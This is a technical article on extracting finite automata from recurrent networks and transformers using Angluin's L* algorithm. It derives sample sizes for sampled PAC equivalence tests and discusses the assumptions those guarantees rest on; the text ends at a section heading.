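# Sampling-based and PAC equivalence tests for extracting automata from neural networks

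## Learning an automaton by questioning a trained network

Automaton extraction builds a small finite-state machine that classifies sequences the way a trained neural network does. The network may have millions of weights that nobody can interpret, but a person can inspect the automaton's states and transitions, and verification software can check them against a specification. One family of extraction methods does not use the weights. An algorithm runs the network on strings it selects, builds an automaton from the results, and then must determine whether the automaton and the network agree on every possible string. This can rarely be determined exactly in practice, so a common method tests agreement on randomly drawn strings instead. Such a test gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with high probability, the automaton disagrees with the network on only a small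 share of the strings that the random source produces.

### Automata and networks as classifiers of strings

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language is any set of strings. The empty string is written λ. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It reads a string from left to right, applies the rule once per symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA recognises it. For example, a two-state DFA recognises the language of strings over {a, b} with an even number of b's.

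A DFA's memory does not grow with its input, so the language of balanced parentheses of unlimited depth is not regular. After n opening parentheses, the DFA would need a different state for every n, since only n closing ones complete the string. By the same reasoning, two strings can share a state if adding the same ending to both always gives two accepted strings or two rejected ones. The algorithm described below searches for endings that separate two strings, so that one is accepted and the other rejected.

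A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads one symbol at a time. At each step, a trained function g computes a new vector of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous one and the current symbol, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t). A second function f maps the final hidden state to accept or reject. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call the pair an RNN-acceptor and note that it is a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. GRUs and LSTMs differ from the simple RNN in the form of g.

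The strings that a trained network accepts make up the network's language, which may differ from the language behind its training examples. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on simple email addresses until it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, yet it still accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. An extracted DFA is supposed to describe the network's language, including its faults, so fitting a DFA to the training data would not serve this purpose. Mayr (2019) notes in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a given set of labelled strings is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases, and that the training data may not be available.

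### L* on balanced parentheses

Learning is considerably easier if the learner can choose its own strings. Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* that two kinds of query are then enough to learn any regular language exactly, with an algorithm called L*. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current hypothesis, a complete DFA, accepts exactly that language. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, meaning a string that the hypothesis classifies wrongly. When the language is that of a trained network, a membership query takes one run of the network.

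The example language is balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them, over the 28 symbols a to z, `(` and `)`. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language, and their extraction method found the same first two counterexamples for both networks, `))` and then `(())`. The run below uses these counterexamples in the same order. All 26 letters behave alike, so `a` stands for any of them.

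L* records its results in an observation table. Each row represents a string and each column represents an ending. A cell holds 1 if the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending, and 0 otherwise. Strings with equal rows share a state. At the start, the only state is the empty string λ, which is also the only column. The network accepts λ and any single letter, but it rejects `(` and `)`. No state yet represents a rejected string, so the table is not closed, in Angluin's term. L* therefore makes `(` a second state and adds rows for `(` followed by each symbol.

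| String | Ending λ | State |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | A |
| `(` | 0 | B |
| `)` | 0 | B |
| `a` | 1 | A |
| `((` | 0 | B |
| `()` | 1 | A |
| `(a` | 0 | B |

The first two rows define the states, and the other five supply the remaining transitions. Every row now matches a state, so L* can form its first hypothesis, a machine with two states, A and B, where A is both the start state and the only accepting state. Letters leave the state unchanged. Either parenthesis leads from A to B. In B, an opening parenthesis leaves the state unchanged and a closing one leads back to A. This machine correctly accepts `()` and `(a)`, but it also wrongly accepts `))`, because the first symbol leads to B and the second back to A. The error occurs because `(` and `)` have the same row, as L* has not yet compared them with an ending added.

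The network rejects `))`, so an equivalence query can return it as a counterexample. To locate the error, L* replaces the part of the counterexample already read with the string that represents the state reached. After the first `)`, the hypothesis is in state B, which `(` represents. Replacing the first `)` with `(` turns `))` into `()`, which the network accepts. The suffix `)` therefore distinguishes the strings `(` and `)`, so L* adds it as a column and makes `)` a separate state. Angluin's original procedure, which Mayr works through on another example, adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows. The rows for `(` and `)` are then equal, but their extensions by the same symbol have different rows. This makes the table inconsistent, so the procedure adds the same new column.

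| String | Ending λ | Ending `)` | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 0 | A |
| `(` | 0 | 1 | B |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | C |
| `a` | 1 | 0 | A |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | C |
| `()` | 1 | 0 | A |
| `(a` | 0 | 1 | B |
| `)(` | 0 | 0 | C |
| `))` | 0 | 0 | C |
| `)a` | 0 | 0 | C |

No symbol leads out of state C. The second hypothesis accepts a string exactly when its parentheses balance and never nest more than one deep. It classifies `(a)b()` correctly but wrongly rejects `(())`, because `((` leads to state C. With `(())` as the next counterexample, the ending `))` separates `((` from `)`, and the result is a four-state machine that is correct up to depth 2. Weiss and colleagues saw this pattern continue, with each counterexample raising the depth by one, though such counterexamples become harder to find at random. If a network had learned the language perfectly, L* would run forever, because every DFA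 would have a counterexample. The GRU had not learned it perfectly, and one of the later counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

For a regular language, the process ends. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, proves this and bounds the number of queries. Let m be the number of states of the smallest DFA for the language, n the length of the longest counterexample, and |Σ| the size of the alphabet. L* needs at most m equivalence queries, about m·log n membership queries to process the counterexamples, and at most m²(1 + |Σ|) membership queries to fill the table. With ten states and three symbols, filling the table takes at most 400 runs of the network, which is very little computation.

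The bound of m equivalence queries holds because L* creates a state only after endings have separated its string from those of all other states. A hypothesis therefore never has more states than the smallest DFA for the network's language, if there is one. So when L* proposed a DFA with 134 states for the email network, its size came from the complexity of the network's language and not from the extraction.

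### Why membership queries are not enough

Every string used to fill the second table has at most three symbols. On such strings, a network that accepts balanced strings only up to depth 1 behaves identically to one that accepts them up to depth 50, so L* builds the same closed table and the same three-state hypothesis for both. The hypothesis is correct for the first network but badly wrong for the second.

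More membership queries would only move the problem to longer strings, because for any finite set of strings the learner has tried, another regular language fits all the results and differs on some untried string. A learner that knew an upper limit on the number of states could in principle try all strings up to a certain length and stop. But a DFA over two symbols that accepts only one secret string of length k needs just k + 2 states, and a learner restricted to membership queries may have to try all 2^k strings of that length before it finds the accepted one. The equivalence query removes both difficulties, since a yes ends the run and a counterexample supplies a suffix that the learner might never have tried.

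### Why a network rarely permits an exact answer

An equivalence query between two DFAs is easy to answer. A program can walk through both machines in parallel, visit each pair of states at most once, and return the first string that only one of them accepts. A neural network has no short list of states to walk through. Checking every string is also impossible, because there are infinitely many. Over the 28 symbols of the parentheses example, there are already about 3 × 10^14 strings of length ten. Weiss and colleagues called the problem "likely to be intractable", and proofs of this exist for several kinds of network.

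Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether two single-layer RNN language models with ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) give the same weight to every string. The proof assumes rational network weights and exact arithmetic. After each symbol, such a model gives a probability to every possible next symbol and to the end of the string. A string's weight is the product of the probabilities given to its symbols and its end.

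Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. For any Turing machine, one can build an RNN over a single symbol that simulates one step of the machine for each symbol it reads. At each step the network gives probability ½ to another symbol and ½ to the end of the string, except at the step where the machine halts, when these probabilities change. A trivial network that always outputs ½ and ½ gives the string of n symbols the weight 2^−(n+1). The two networks give every string the same weight exactly when the Turing machine never halts, so an algorithm for deciding equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

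A finite-state machine could do everything the trivial network in this argument does. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) replaced that network with a one-state probabilistic automaton, proving that equivalence between a probabilistic automaton and a ReLU language model is also undecidable.

These theorems concern networks that assign weights to strings, whereas L* deals with networks that accept or reject them. Marzouk and de la Higuera turn weights into decisions with a cut-point, so that the network accepts every string whose weight is at least that value. They leave open whether one can decide if the resulting language equals that of a given DFA. A construction by Chen and colleagues appears to show that this is undecidable for exact arithmetic. For any Turing machine, it yields an RNN in which every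 string weighs less than 0.12 if the machine never halts and some string weighs at least 0.25 if it does. With a cut-point of 0.2, the network accepts no strings exactly when the machine never halts. Deciding whether it is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything, the simplest hypothesis L* can propose, is then as hard as the halting problem. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, also proves that no algorithm decides whether the language of an RNN is empty.

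Marzouk and de la Higuera show that comparing an automaton with a language model becomes decidable when only strings up to some length m are checked, but that it is EXP-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness result depends on writing m in binary, so that a short input can specify an enormous length. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the probabilities assigned by the automaton and the network differ by more than a given amount on some string of bounded length, and they argue that this carries over to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. These results are less relevant to extraction than they seem, because the hard part of their construction is in the probabilistic automaton, and the network is a two-unit device without memory. L* instead compares a small, simple hypothesis with a complicated network.

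Real networks use finite precision, so the undecidability result does not apply to them. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, observe that an RNN with D hidden numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, so the parallel walk would eventually finish. The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on parentheses has two layers of 50 hidden numbers, which at 32 bits each makes 2^3200 states. Most of these may be unreachable, but finding out which ones requires the same search. Weiss and colleagues tried a much coarser search, an older method that only splits the range of each hidden number in two. On networks trained on languages with ten-state DFAs, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states. Finite precision also helps only while the network just reads a string. *Differentiable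 Exact Learning* (2026) proves that the halting problem returns once the network acts as a controller in an unbounded environment.

The finite-precision problem is even harder for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each position attends to a single other position. They proved that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. For some of these transformers, the shortest accepted string has a length doubly exponential in the size of the network. If L* were learning one of them and proposed the DFA that rejects every string, even the shortest counterexample would be too long to write down.

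These are worst-case results about networks designed to be difficult. A network trained on a small regular language may be far more tractable. In 36 of 54 experiments with random regular languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered exactly the language they had trained the network on. Even in those cases, they had no proof that the DFA and the network agreed on every string, because their equivalence check was approximate.

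Extraction methods use three substitutes for the exact equivalence query. Random sampling draws strings from a chosen probability distribution and accepts the hypothesis if the network agrees with it on all of them. Weiss and colleagues compare the hypothesis with an abstraction of the network, a finite automaton built by dividing its hidden states into regions, and run the network on any string on which the two automata disagree. Systematic test suites, developed for checking hardware and software against a specification, contain enough strings to expose any error if the smallest DFA for the network's language has no more than a chosen number of states.

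## Replacing the equivalence answer with a random sample

Angluin proposed replacing equivalence queries with random sampling in the 1987 paper that introduced L*. Her 1988 paper, *Queries and Concept Learning*, extended the method to any exact learner that uses equivalence queries. She had in mind human experts, who can classify an example but may not be able to confirm a complete definition. A trained network has the same limitation. She also notes that Knobe and Knobe had used random testing in 1976, in a method for learning context-free grammars.

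### The sampled equivalence test

The user first chooses a sampling distribution D, which gives every string a probability. A simple choice is the uniform distribution over strings of length ten. The disagreement set contains the strings that the hypothesis and the network classify differently, and the error under D is the probability that a string drawn from D falls in this set. The user also sets a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable error under D, and a failure probability δ, the allowed chance that the procedure accepts a hypothesis with a larger error.

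L* runs as before until its table yields a hypothesis. For the i-th hypothesis, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw r_i strings from D, independently of each other and of all earlier strings.
2. Run the network and the hypothesis on each string.
3. If they disagree on a string, give it to L* as a counterexample and continue learning.
4. If they agree on all r_i strings, stop and output the hypothesis.

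A "no" from this test is always correct, because the counterexample is a real string that the network and the DFA classify differently, but a "yes" can be wrong. Testing each string takes one run of the network and one walk through the DFA. The remaining step is to choose r_i so that a wrong "yes" is unlikely.

### How many strings one test needs

Suppose that a hypothesis has an error under D of p, and that p is larger than ε. One string drawn from D misses the disagreement set with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and all r strings miss the set with probability

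(1 − p)^r < (1 − ε)^r ≤ e^(−εr).

The last step uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), which holds for every number x. A bad hypothesis therefore passes with probability below δ as soon as e^(−εr) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the sample size is 300 strings. Solving 0.99^r ≤ 0.05 directly gives 299, so the exponential approximation adds one string.

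The formula does not depend on the size of the network, the number of states in the hypothesis, the size of the alphabet or the length of the strings. Halving the tolerated error ε doubles the sample. Reducing the failure probability δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, only raises the sample from 300 to 761 strings, because δ enters through a logarithm.

The sample is small because the test looks for a single disagreement and does not measure how many there are. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2023) estimates the error between two machines by counting disagreements in a sample. Coming within α of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ takes ln(2/γ)/(2α²) strings. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, that is 18,445 strings, about sixty times as many as the test needs. The number of strings needed for the estimate grows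 with 1/α², while the number needed for the test grows only with 1/ε.

### Dividing the failure probability over the tests

A sample of 300 strings would be enough if L* proposed only one hypothesis, but it may propose dozens, and each bad one could pass its test. If ten bad hypotheses each pass with probability just under 5%, the chance that the procedure accepts one of them can approach 40%. The failure probabilities of the individual tests must therefore add up to at most δ.

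If the number of tests were known in advance, each could receive an equal share. It depends on the number of states that the network's language requires, which is what L* is trying to find out. Angluin's solution was to halve the share each time, so that test 1 may fail with probability δ/2, test 2 with δ/4, and test i with δ/2^i. The shares add up to δ however many tests there are. Replacing δ with δ/2^i in the formula for a single test gives

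r_i = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that the procedure ever outputs a hypothesis with error above ε is then at most

Σ (1 − ε)^(r_i) ≤ Σ δ/2^i ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first three tests need 369, 439 and 508 strings, and the tenth needs 993. Each test needs about 69 more strings than the one before, since (ln 2)/0.01 is 69.3. Ye and colleagues number their rounds from zero and replace i with i + 1 in the formula, which gives the same sizes. Mayr uses the formula unchanged, with the trained network answering all the membership queries.

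Because the sum runs over all i, the bound covers every test L* might reach, even when the network's language is not regular and L* may propose hypotheses indefinitely. The probability that the procedure ever accepts a hypothesis whose error exceeds the tolerance is still at most δ.

In the parentheses example, let D give equal probability to all strings of length ten over the 28 symbols, and suppose that the network classifies all of them correctly. Counting the ways parentheses can occur among the ten symbols gives the first, two-state hypothesis an error of about 4%. A hypothesis with this error passes a test of 369 strings about once in three million runs, and a counterexample turns up after 25 strings on average. The three-state machine that L* proposes next is wrong only on balanced strings that nest more than one deep, which make up about 0.022% of strings under D, or one in 4,500.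 This error is far below the tolerance, so accepting the machine is allowed, and it passes its test of 439 strings with probability 91%. The procedure therefore usually stops at three states, although the network's language needs more.

### A more cautious schedule

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a different sample size, ⌈(i/ε) ln(2/δ)⌉. It matches Angluin's at the first test (369 strings), but at the tenth it is 3,689 strings, compared with Angluin's 993. The factor i now multiplies ln(1/δ) as well as ln 2, so the i-th test may fail with probability at most (δ/2)^i instead of δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to δ/(2 − δ), or about 2.6% when δ is 5%. The schedule is valid, but it uses only slightly more than half of the allowed failure probability, nearly all of it on the first test.

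The extra strings can still be useful, because a hypothesis that passes a larger test probably has a smaller error. Mayr and colleagues give (1/m) ln(1/δ) as the error certified by a final test of m strings. This formula gives the last test the whole of δ, which is valid if only one hypothesis is tested. But a hypothesis that L* reaches after nine failures had nine predecessors that could have passed by luck. If the i-th test gets δ/2^i instead, the certified error is (1/m)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2). For a pass at the tenth test with 3,689 strings, the first formula gives 0.08% and the corrected one 0.27%, both well under the 1% that the user asked for.

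### Why every test needs fresh strings

The derivation requires a new sample for each hypothesis, even though reusing strings whose labels are already known would save runs of the network. It assumes that the hypothesis is fixed before the strings are drawn, so that each string has the same chance of exposing an error. Once L* has used counterexamples from a sample, the next hypothesis depends on that sample.

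Suppose a program kept the 369 strings from the first test and took all its counterexamples from them. L* would fix one error after another and stop only when a hypothesis agreed with the network on all 369. That agreement would no longer be evidence about other strings, because it would be the condition for stopping. A DFA can reproduce any finite list of labels, for instance by accepting exactly the positive strings on the list. The program would be evaluating the hypothesis on its own training data.

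If each test draws fresh strings, the argument holds even though the rounds depend on each other. The i-th hypothesis may depend in any way on earlier samples and membership queries, but it is a fixed DFA by the time the i-th sample is drawn, so the new strings are independent of it. The bound for one test therefore applies whatever happened before, and the bounds can be added without assuming that the tests are independent.

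A single sample can serve for all tests if it is large enough to rule out every bad DFA that L* might propose. This requires a limit on the number of states. Over an alphabet of two symbols, there are at most 10^20 × 2^10 DFAs with ten states, because each of the 20 transitions has ten possible targets and each state either accepts or rejects. Each bad one passes r tests with probability at most e^(−εr). With ε = 0.01, the sample must contain 5,598 strings for these probabilities to add up to at most 0.05. This is fewer than the 6,813 strings that ten fresh tests can use in total. But with the 28 symbols of the parentheses example, there are so many more possible DFAs that the single sample must contain 65,466 strings, while the fresh tests need no more than before. Fresh tests also work without a limit on the number of states, which the user of an extraction method seldom knows.

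### What a whole extraction costs

L* needs at most n tests when the smallest DFA for the network's language has n states. Adding their sample sizes gives at most

(1/ε)(n ln(1/δ) + (n(n + 1)/2) ln 2)

strings, plus at most n for rounding up. For ten states with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the total is 6,813. With three symbols, filling the table adds at most 400 runs, so the network spends most of its time on random strings.

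The total grows roughly in proportion to n while n is small and the first term dominates, then with n² once the second term dominates, because later tests use more strings. A target as large as the 134-state DFA from the email network could take 134 tests and about 667,000 strings, with 9,588 in the last test.

The total grows quadratically because Angluin's formula halves the share of δ at every test. The derivation only requires that the shares add up to at most δ, so they can shrink more slowly. For example, the shares 6δ/(π²i²) add up to δ, since the sum of 1/i² over all positive integers is π²/6. The sample size for test i then contains 2 ln i where Angluin's formula has i ln 2, and the total grows only slightly faster than n. The table compares the schedules for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

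| | Shares δ/2^i (Angluin) | Shares (δ/2)^i (Mayr and colleagues) | Shares 6δ/(π²i²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 369 | 369 | 350 |
| Test 2 | 439 | 738 | 488 |
| Test 3 | 508 | 1,107 | 570 |
| Test 10 | 993 | 3,689 | 810 |
| Test 134 | 9,588 | 49,431 | 1,329 |
| Total for 10 tests | 6,813 | 20,293 | 6,519 |
| Total for 134 tests | about 667,000 | about 3.34 million | about 152,000 |

The choice of shares hardly matters for a small automaton, but for a large one, slowly shrinking shares cut Angluin's total sample size by more than three quarters without weakening the guarantee.

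All these totals are upper limits. Most runs use much less, because a failed test can stop at its first counterexample and only the final, successful test has to use its full sample. If the program draws strings until it finds a counterexample, a hypothesis with error p takes 1/p strings on average. If L* goes through nine hypotheses with errors of at least 5% and the tenth is correct, the nine failed tests take at most about 20 strings each on average, and the complete run needs fewer than 1,200 on average. A program that finishes a failed test can choose the shortest counterexample it finds, which adds fewer rows to the table in Angluin's original procedure than a longer one would.

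Mayr and colleagues measured test size and extraction time on a recurrent network they had trained on balanced parentheses with one additional symbol, running the extraction five times for each setting. With ε and δ both at 0.005, a test contained 1,899 strings on average. Reducing ε alone to 0.00005 increased this slightly more than a hundredfold, to 203,007 strings. Reducing δ to 0.00005 as well increased it only to 295,111. The average time for a complete extraction rose from 3 seconds to 10 and then to 12. Even a tolerance of one string in 20,000 was therefore practical for a network of this kind, although each string would take longer to run on a larger model.

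### From exact learning to PAC learning

The guarantee that Angluin's conversion provides is an instance of a general definition that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes a learner that receives correctly labelled examples drawn from a distribution D and knows in advance only that the labelling rule belongs to some class. The learner PAC-learns the class if, for every rule in it, every D and every ε and δ, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Servedio explains that ε is needed because exact learning might require seeing every possible example to rule out rare exceptions, and δ is needed because any random sample may be unrepresentative.

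The definition requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution D, and the error to be measured under the same D that supplies the examples. Angluin's conversion meets the first requirement because the derivation of r_i does not assume anything about D. A program that queries a network has an advantage over Valiant's learner, because its user can choose D instead of having to accept a given distribution.

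By Angluin's result, if an algorithm learns a class exactly with a reasonable number of equivalence queries, replacing those queries with samples turns it into a PAC learner and increases its running time only moderately. The PAC learner still asks any membership queries that the exact learner asks. L* with sampled tests is therefore an efficient PAC learner for DFAs if it can ask membership queries. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and the length of the longest counterexample, which depends on the lengths of the strings that D produces.

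The opposite conversion can fail. Angluin gives an example in which the target language contains exactly one string of n binary digits, and every equivalence query must propose a language of this kind. An adversary can answer each proposal {x} with "no" and return x as the counterexample, since x belongs to the proposal and not to the target. Each query then eliminates only one string, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20.

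A PAC learner can succeed with (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n ln 2) random examples, or 3,372 for n = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains every string whose probability under D exceeds ε/2. If the secret string appears, its label identifies it and the learner outputs it. If not, the learner outputs any string that it has not seen. Neither the secret string nor the output then has a probability above ε/2, and the two languages disagree only on these two strings, so the error is at most ε. The PAC learner is no better at finding a rare string, but it doesn't have to find one because the PAC criterion allows an error of up to ε.

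This separation depends on the restriction on the queries. A learner that may propose the empty language receives the secret string as its first counterexample, and L* proposes the empty language when its first DFA rejects every string. Avrim Blum later proved a separation that holds even when the learner may propose hypotheses in any form. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then PAC learning is a weaker requirement than exact learning, because there are classes that an algorithm can PAC-learn efficiently but that no efficient algorithm can learn exactly from equivalence queries.

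### Why random examples alone are not enough

One could also try to replace the membership queries with random samples. The learner would then receive a large set of random strings with the network's labels and fit a DFA to them. Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. The single-sample calculation above showed that 5,598 labelled strings are enough to identify a good ten-state DFA over two symbols, if the learner can find one that fits them all.

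Finding the smallest such DFA is NP-complete, but a learner might instead fit a larger DFA or a different kind of predictor. Servedio distinguishes hardness results like this one, which concern one form of hypothesis, from those that hold for every form. Kearns and Valiant proved the first results that hold for every form in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. They showed that if certain cryptographic problems have no efficient solution, no efficient algorithm can predict the labels of an arbitrary DFA from random examples under every distribution. L* overcomes this barrier for DFAs by using membership queries, so these queries are the essential part of the method, and the random strings only check its results.

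Parity shows what membership queries add. A parity function accepts a binary string of length N if the string has an odd number of ones in a secret subset of its positions. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* that a DFA with 2N + 1 states can compute this. For N = 30, the DFA has 61 states, and there are about a billion possible subsets. Suppose a learner can only ask for statistics, such as the share of positive strings among those with a one in position 3, and receives approximate answers. If all strings are equally likely, the labels of two different subsets agree on exactly half of them. A nearly correct guess therefore looks no better than a completely wrong one, and the learner needs either an enormous number of questions or extremely precise answers. A learner with membership queries can test the 30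 strings that contain a single one. The string with its one in position j is accepted exactly when j is in the subset, so 30 queries reveal the whole subset.

Parity does not prove the cryptographic result, however, because a learner given individual strings with correct labels can treat each as a linear equation and solve for the subset. Only a learner limited to statistics fails. This limitation can also apply to neural networks. Giapitzakis and colleagues cite Abbe and others (2021), who showed that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, has the same power as learning from statistics when it uses large batches or low-precision gradients. A network may therefore fail to learn a parity language from its training examples. L* does not have this difficulty when finding out what the network learned instead, because it can choose its own strings.

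It is less clear how much of the hardness remains for typical automata and ordinary distributions. Giapitzakis and colleagues point out that the negative results often rely on an input distribution designed by an adversary. Angluin and others showed in 2010 that even a DFA with randomly chosen transitions is hard to learn from statistics under such a distribution. They left open whether it is also hard when all strings are equally likely. An efficient algorithm for that case would make membership queries less important for networks whose languages resemble those of random DFAs, though it would not help with parity.

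Regular expressions, the pattern notation that programmers use to search text, describe regular languages. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves that they are hard to PAC-learn under standard assumptions, both for arbitrary distributions and when all strings are equally likely. The proof for arbitrary distributions translates a known hard problem, learning logical formulas that are an OR of ANDs, into learning regular expressions.

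The theorem does not carry over to DFAs, because an expression can be exponentially shorter than the smallest DFA for the same language. For example, the strings over {a, b} whose k-th symbol from the end is an a have an expression of length proportional to k, but a DFA for them needs 2^k states to track the last k symbols. An efficient learner of expressions must run in time polynomial in the length of the expression, whereas L* may take time polynomial in the number of states. For k = 20, L* would need more than a million states to represent the language exactly, however its equivalence queries are answered.

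## What the guarantee says and what it leaves out

Angluin's derivation bounds the probability of one event, in which the procedure stops and outputs a hypothesis whose error under D is larger than ε. If N(w) is the network's label for a string w, and A(w) is the label that a DFA A gives it, the guarantee is

Pr[ the procedure outputs a DFA A with Pr_{w∼D}[A(w) ≠ N(w)] > ε ] ≤ δ.

The inner probability in the formula is the error under D, and the outer one is taken over all the random strings drawn in all the tests of a run. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses the same sample sizes for automata that read trees instead of strings, and accordingly states δ as a bound over the entire history of equivalence queries. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, on average at most 5 runs in 100 end with an automaton that disagrees with the network on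 more than 1% of the strings from D.

The guarantee allows good hypotheses to fail the test. A hypothesis with an error of 0.5%, half of what the user tolerates, passes a test of 369 strings only 16% of the time. The guarantee also limits only the total probability of the strings on which the network and the DFA disagree, not which strings they are. An error of 1% could consist entirely of strings that the network rejects and the DFA accepts, which matters a great deal if the network is a filter.

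The proof requires that the network give each string a fixed label, that the test strings be independent draws from one distribution D, and that each hypothesis be complete before the program draws the strings that test it. The conclusion is useful only if D is a distribution that matters to the user.

### The network must give each string one label

The disagreement set is well defined only if every string has a definite label. A trained classifier that runs in a fixed numerical setting meets this condition. A language model that samples its output may accept a string on one run and reject it on the next.

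Suppose that each run of the network returns the wrong label with a small probability η, independently of all other runs. A hypothesis with error p then appears to disagree with the network on one draw with probability p + η(1 − 2p). This is at least p when p is at most one half, and at least one half when p is larger, so the bound on accepting a bad hypothesis still holds. However, a "no" may now be wrong. With η = 0.001, a correct hypothesis passes a test of 369 strings 69% of the time and a test of 993 strings 37% of the time. Each false counterexample makes L* search for a state that does not exist. A wrong label in the observation table is worse, because L* never queries a string twice and never merges two states once it has separated them.

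A program can make the labels stable by storing the first answer for each string. The language is then well defined, but it includes the errors. Ye and colleagues analysed devices that invert a DFA's answer on each string with a small probability. They proved that the resulting language is almost surely not recursively enumerable, meaning no algorithm can list its strings. No DFA recognises such a language, so L* may never reach a correct hypothesis, and Ye and colleagues limited the number of rounds.

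Labels that depend on something the test holds constant are more dangerous. If the network runs in one configuration during extraction and another in use, the test's answers are all consistent, but the guarantee applies only to the configuration used during extraction.

### The test strings must be independent draws from one distribution

The factor (1 − ε)^r in the proof is valid only for independent draws. Suppose a program draws 41 random strings and makes nine versions of each, for example by changing a letter that the network ignores. If the nine versions of a string are always all inside or all outside the disagreement set, the 369 strings provide only as much evidence as 41 independent draws. A hypothesis with an error of 1% then passes with probability 66%, compared with 2.5% for 369 independent strings. Consecutive entries in a log file can be dependent in the same way.

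Strings that the learner selects are not draws from D either. Da Silva and Yovine extract grammars for languages with nested brackets from networks, using an equivalence test that draws random trees encoding strings. While the learner runs, a side program also tests the network on the ill-formed strings, those with unmatched brackets, that the learner queries. They applied this to a transformer that had learned balanced strings with one kind of bracket. When the learner treated every ill-formed string as rejected, whatever the network's answer, the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-formed strings tested (42%). Using the network's real answers led the learner to query many more ill-formed strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 (79%).

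The network was the same both times, and the two percentages differ because the answers the learner received determined its later questions. Neither is therefore an estimate of how often the transformer accepts an ill-formed string. Da Silva and Yovine point out that such an estimate would need a sampler that draws from a fixed distribution, independently of the learner. A single accepted ill-formed string still proves that the network's language contains more than balanced strings. Chosen strings can refute a hypothesis as well as random ones can, but when no counterexample turns up, only random strings support a probability statement.

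Some programs change the distribution as they run, perhaps by drawing longer strings for later hypotheses. The proof still holds, because the bound for each test concerns only the strings drawn for that test. But the bound on the accepted automaton's error then applies only under the distribution used in the last test, and the user cannot know in advance which test will be last.

### The hypothesis must come before its strings

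Drawing fresh strings for every test satisfies this condition within a single run, but the condition is easier to violate across runs. Suppose a user extracts an automaton 20 times with different random seeds and keeps the smallest result. Each run has a failure probability of at most 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 runs accepts a bad automaton can be as high as 64%. Choosing the smallest automaton tends to pick those runs, because L* adds states as it finds counterexamples, so a run that stopped too early has fewer states.

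The user can divide δ by 20, which adds about 300 strings to every test at ε = 0.01. Choosing the automaton first and then testing it once more on 300 new strings takes fewer strings, because δ doesn't need to be divided when the automaton is chosen before the strings are drawn.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem for automata that read sequences of numbers and can store values to compare later. The learner searches for a good automaton by trial and error. It makes no equivalence queries in Angluin's sense, but it submits up to B candidates in turn to a random test. Each test uses new samples and is allowed 1/B of the total failure probability. A candidate passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 sequences, whereas Angluin's test allows no disagreement. An automaton whose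 true agreement with the network is below 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing one such test. Angluin's test with 600 strings would guarantee about 99.5% agreement, but a compact automaton for a complicated network might never pass it.

The network must also be fixed in advance. If a developer retrains it on counterexamples from a test, the new network must be tested on new strings, and the test's results for the old weights do not apply to the new ones.

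### The sampled distribution must be the one that matters

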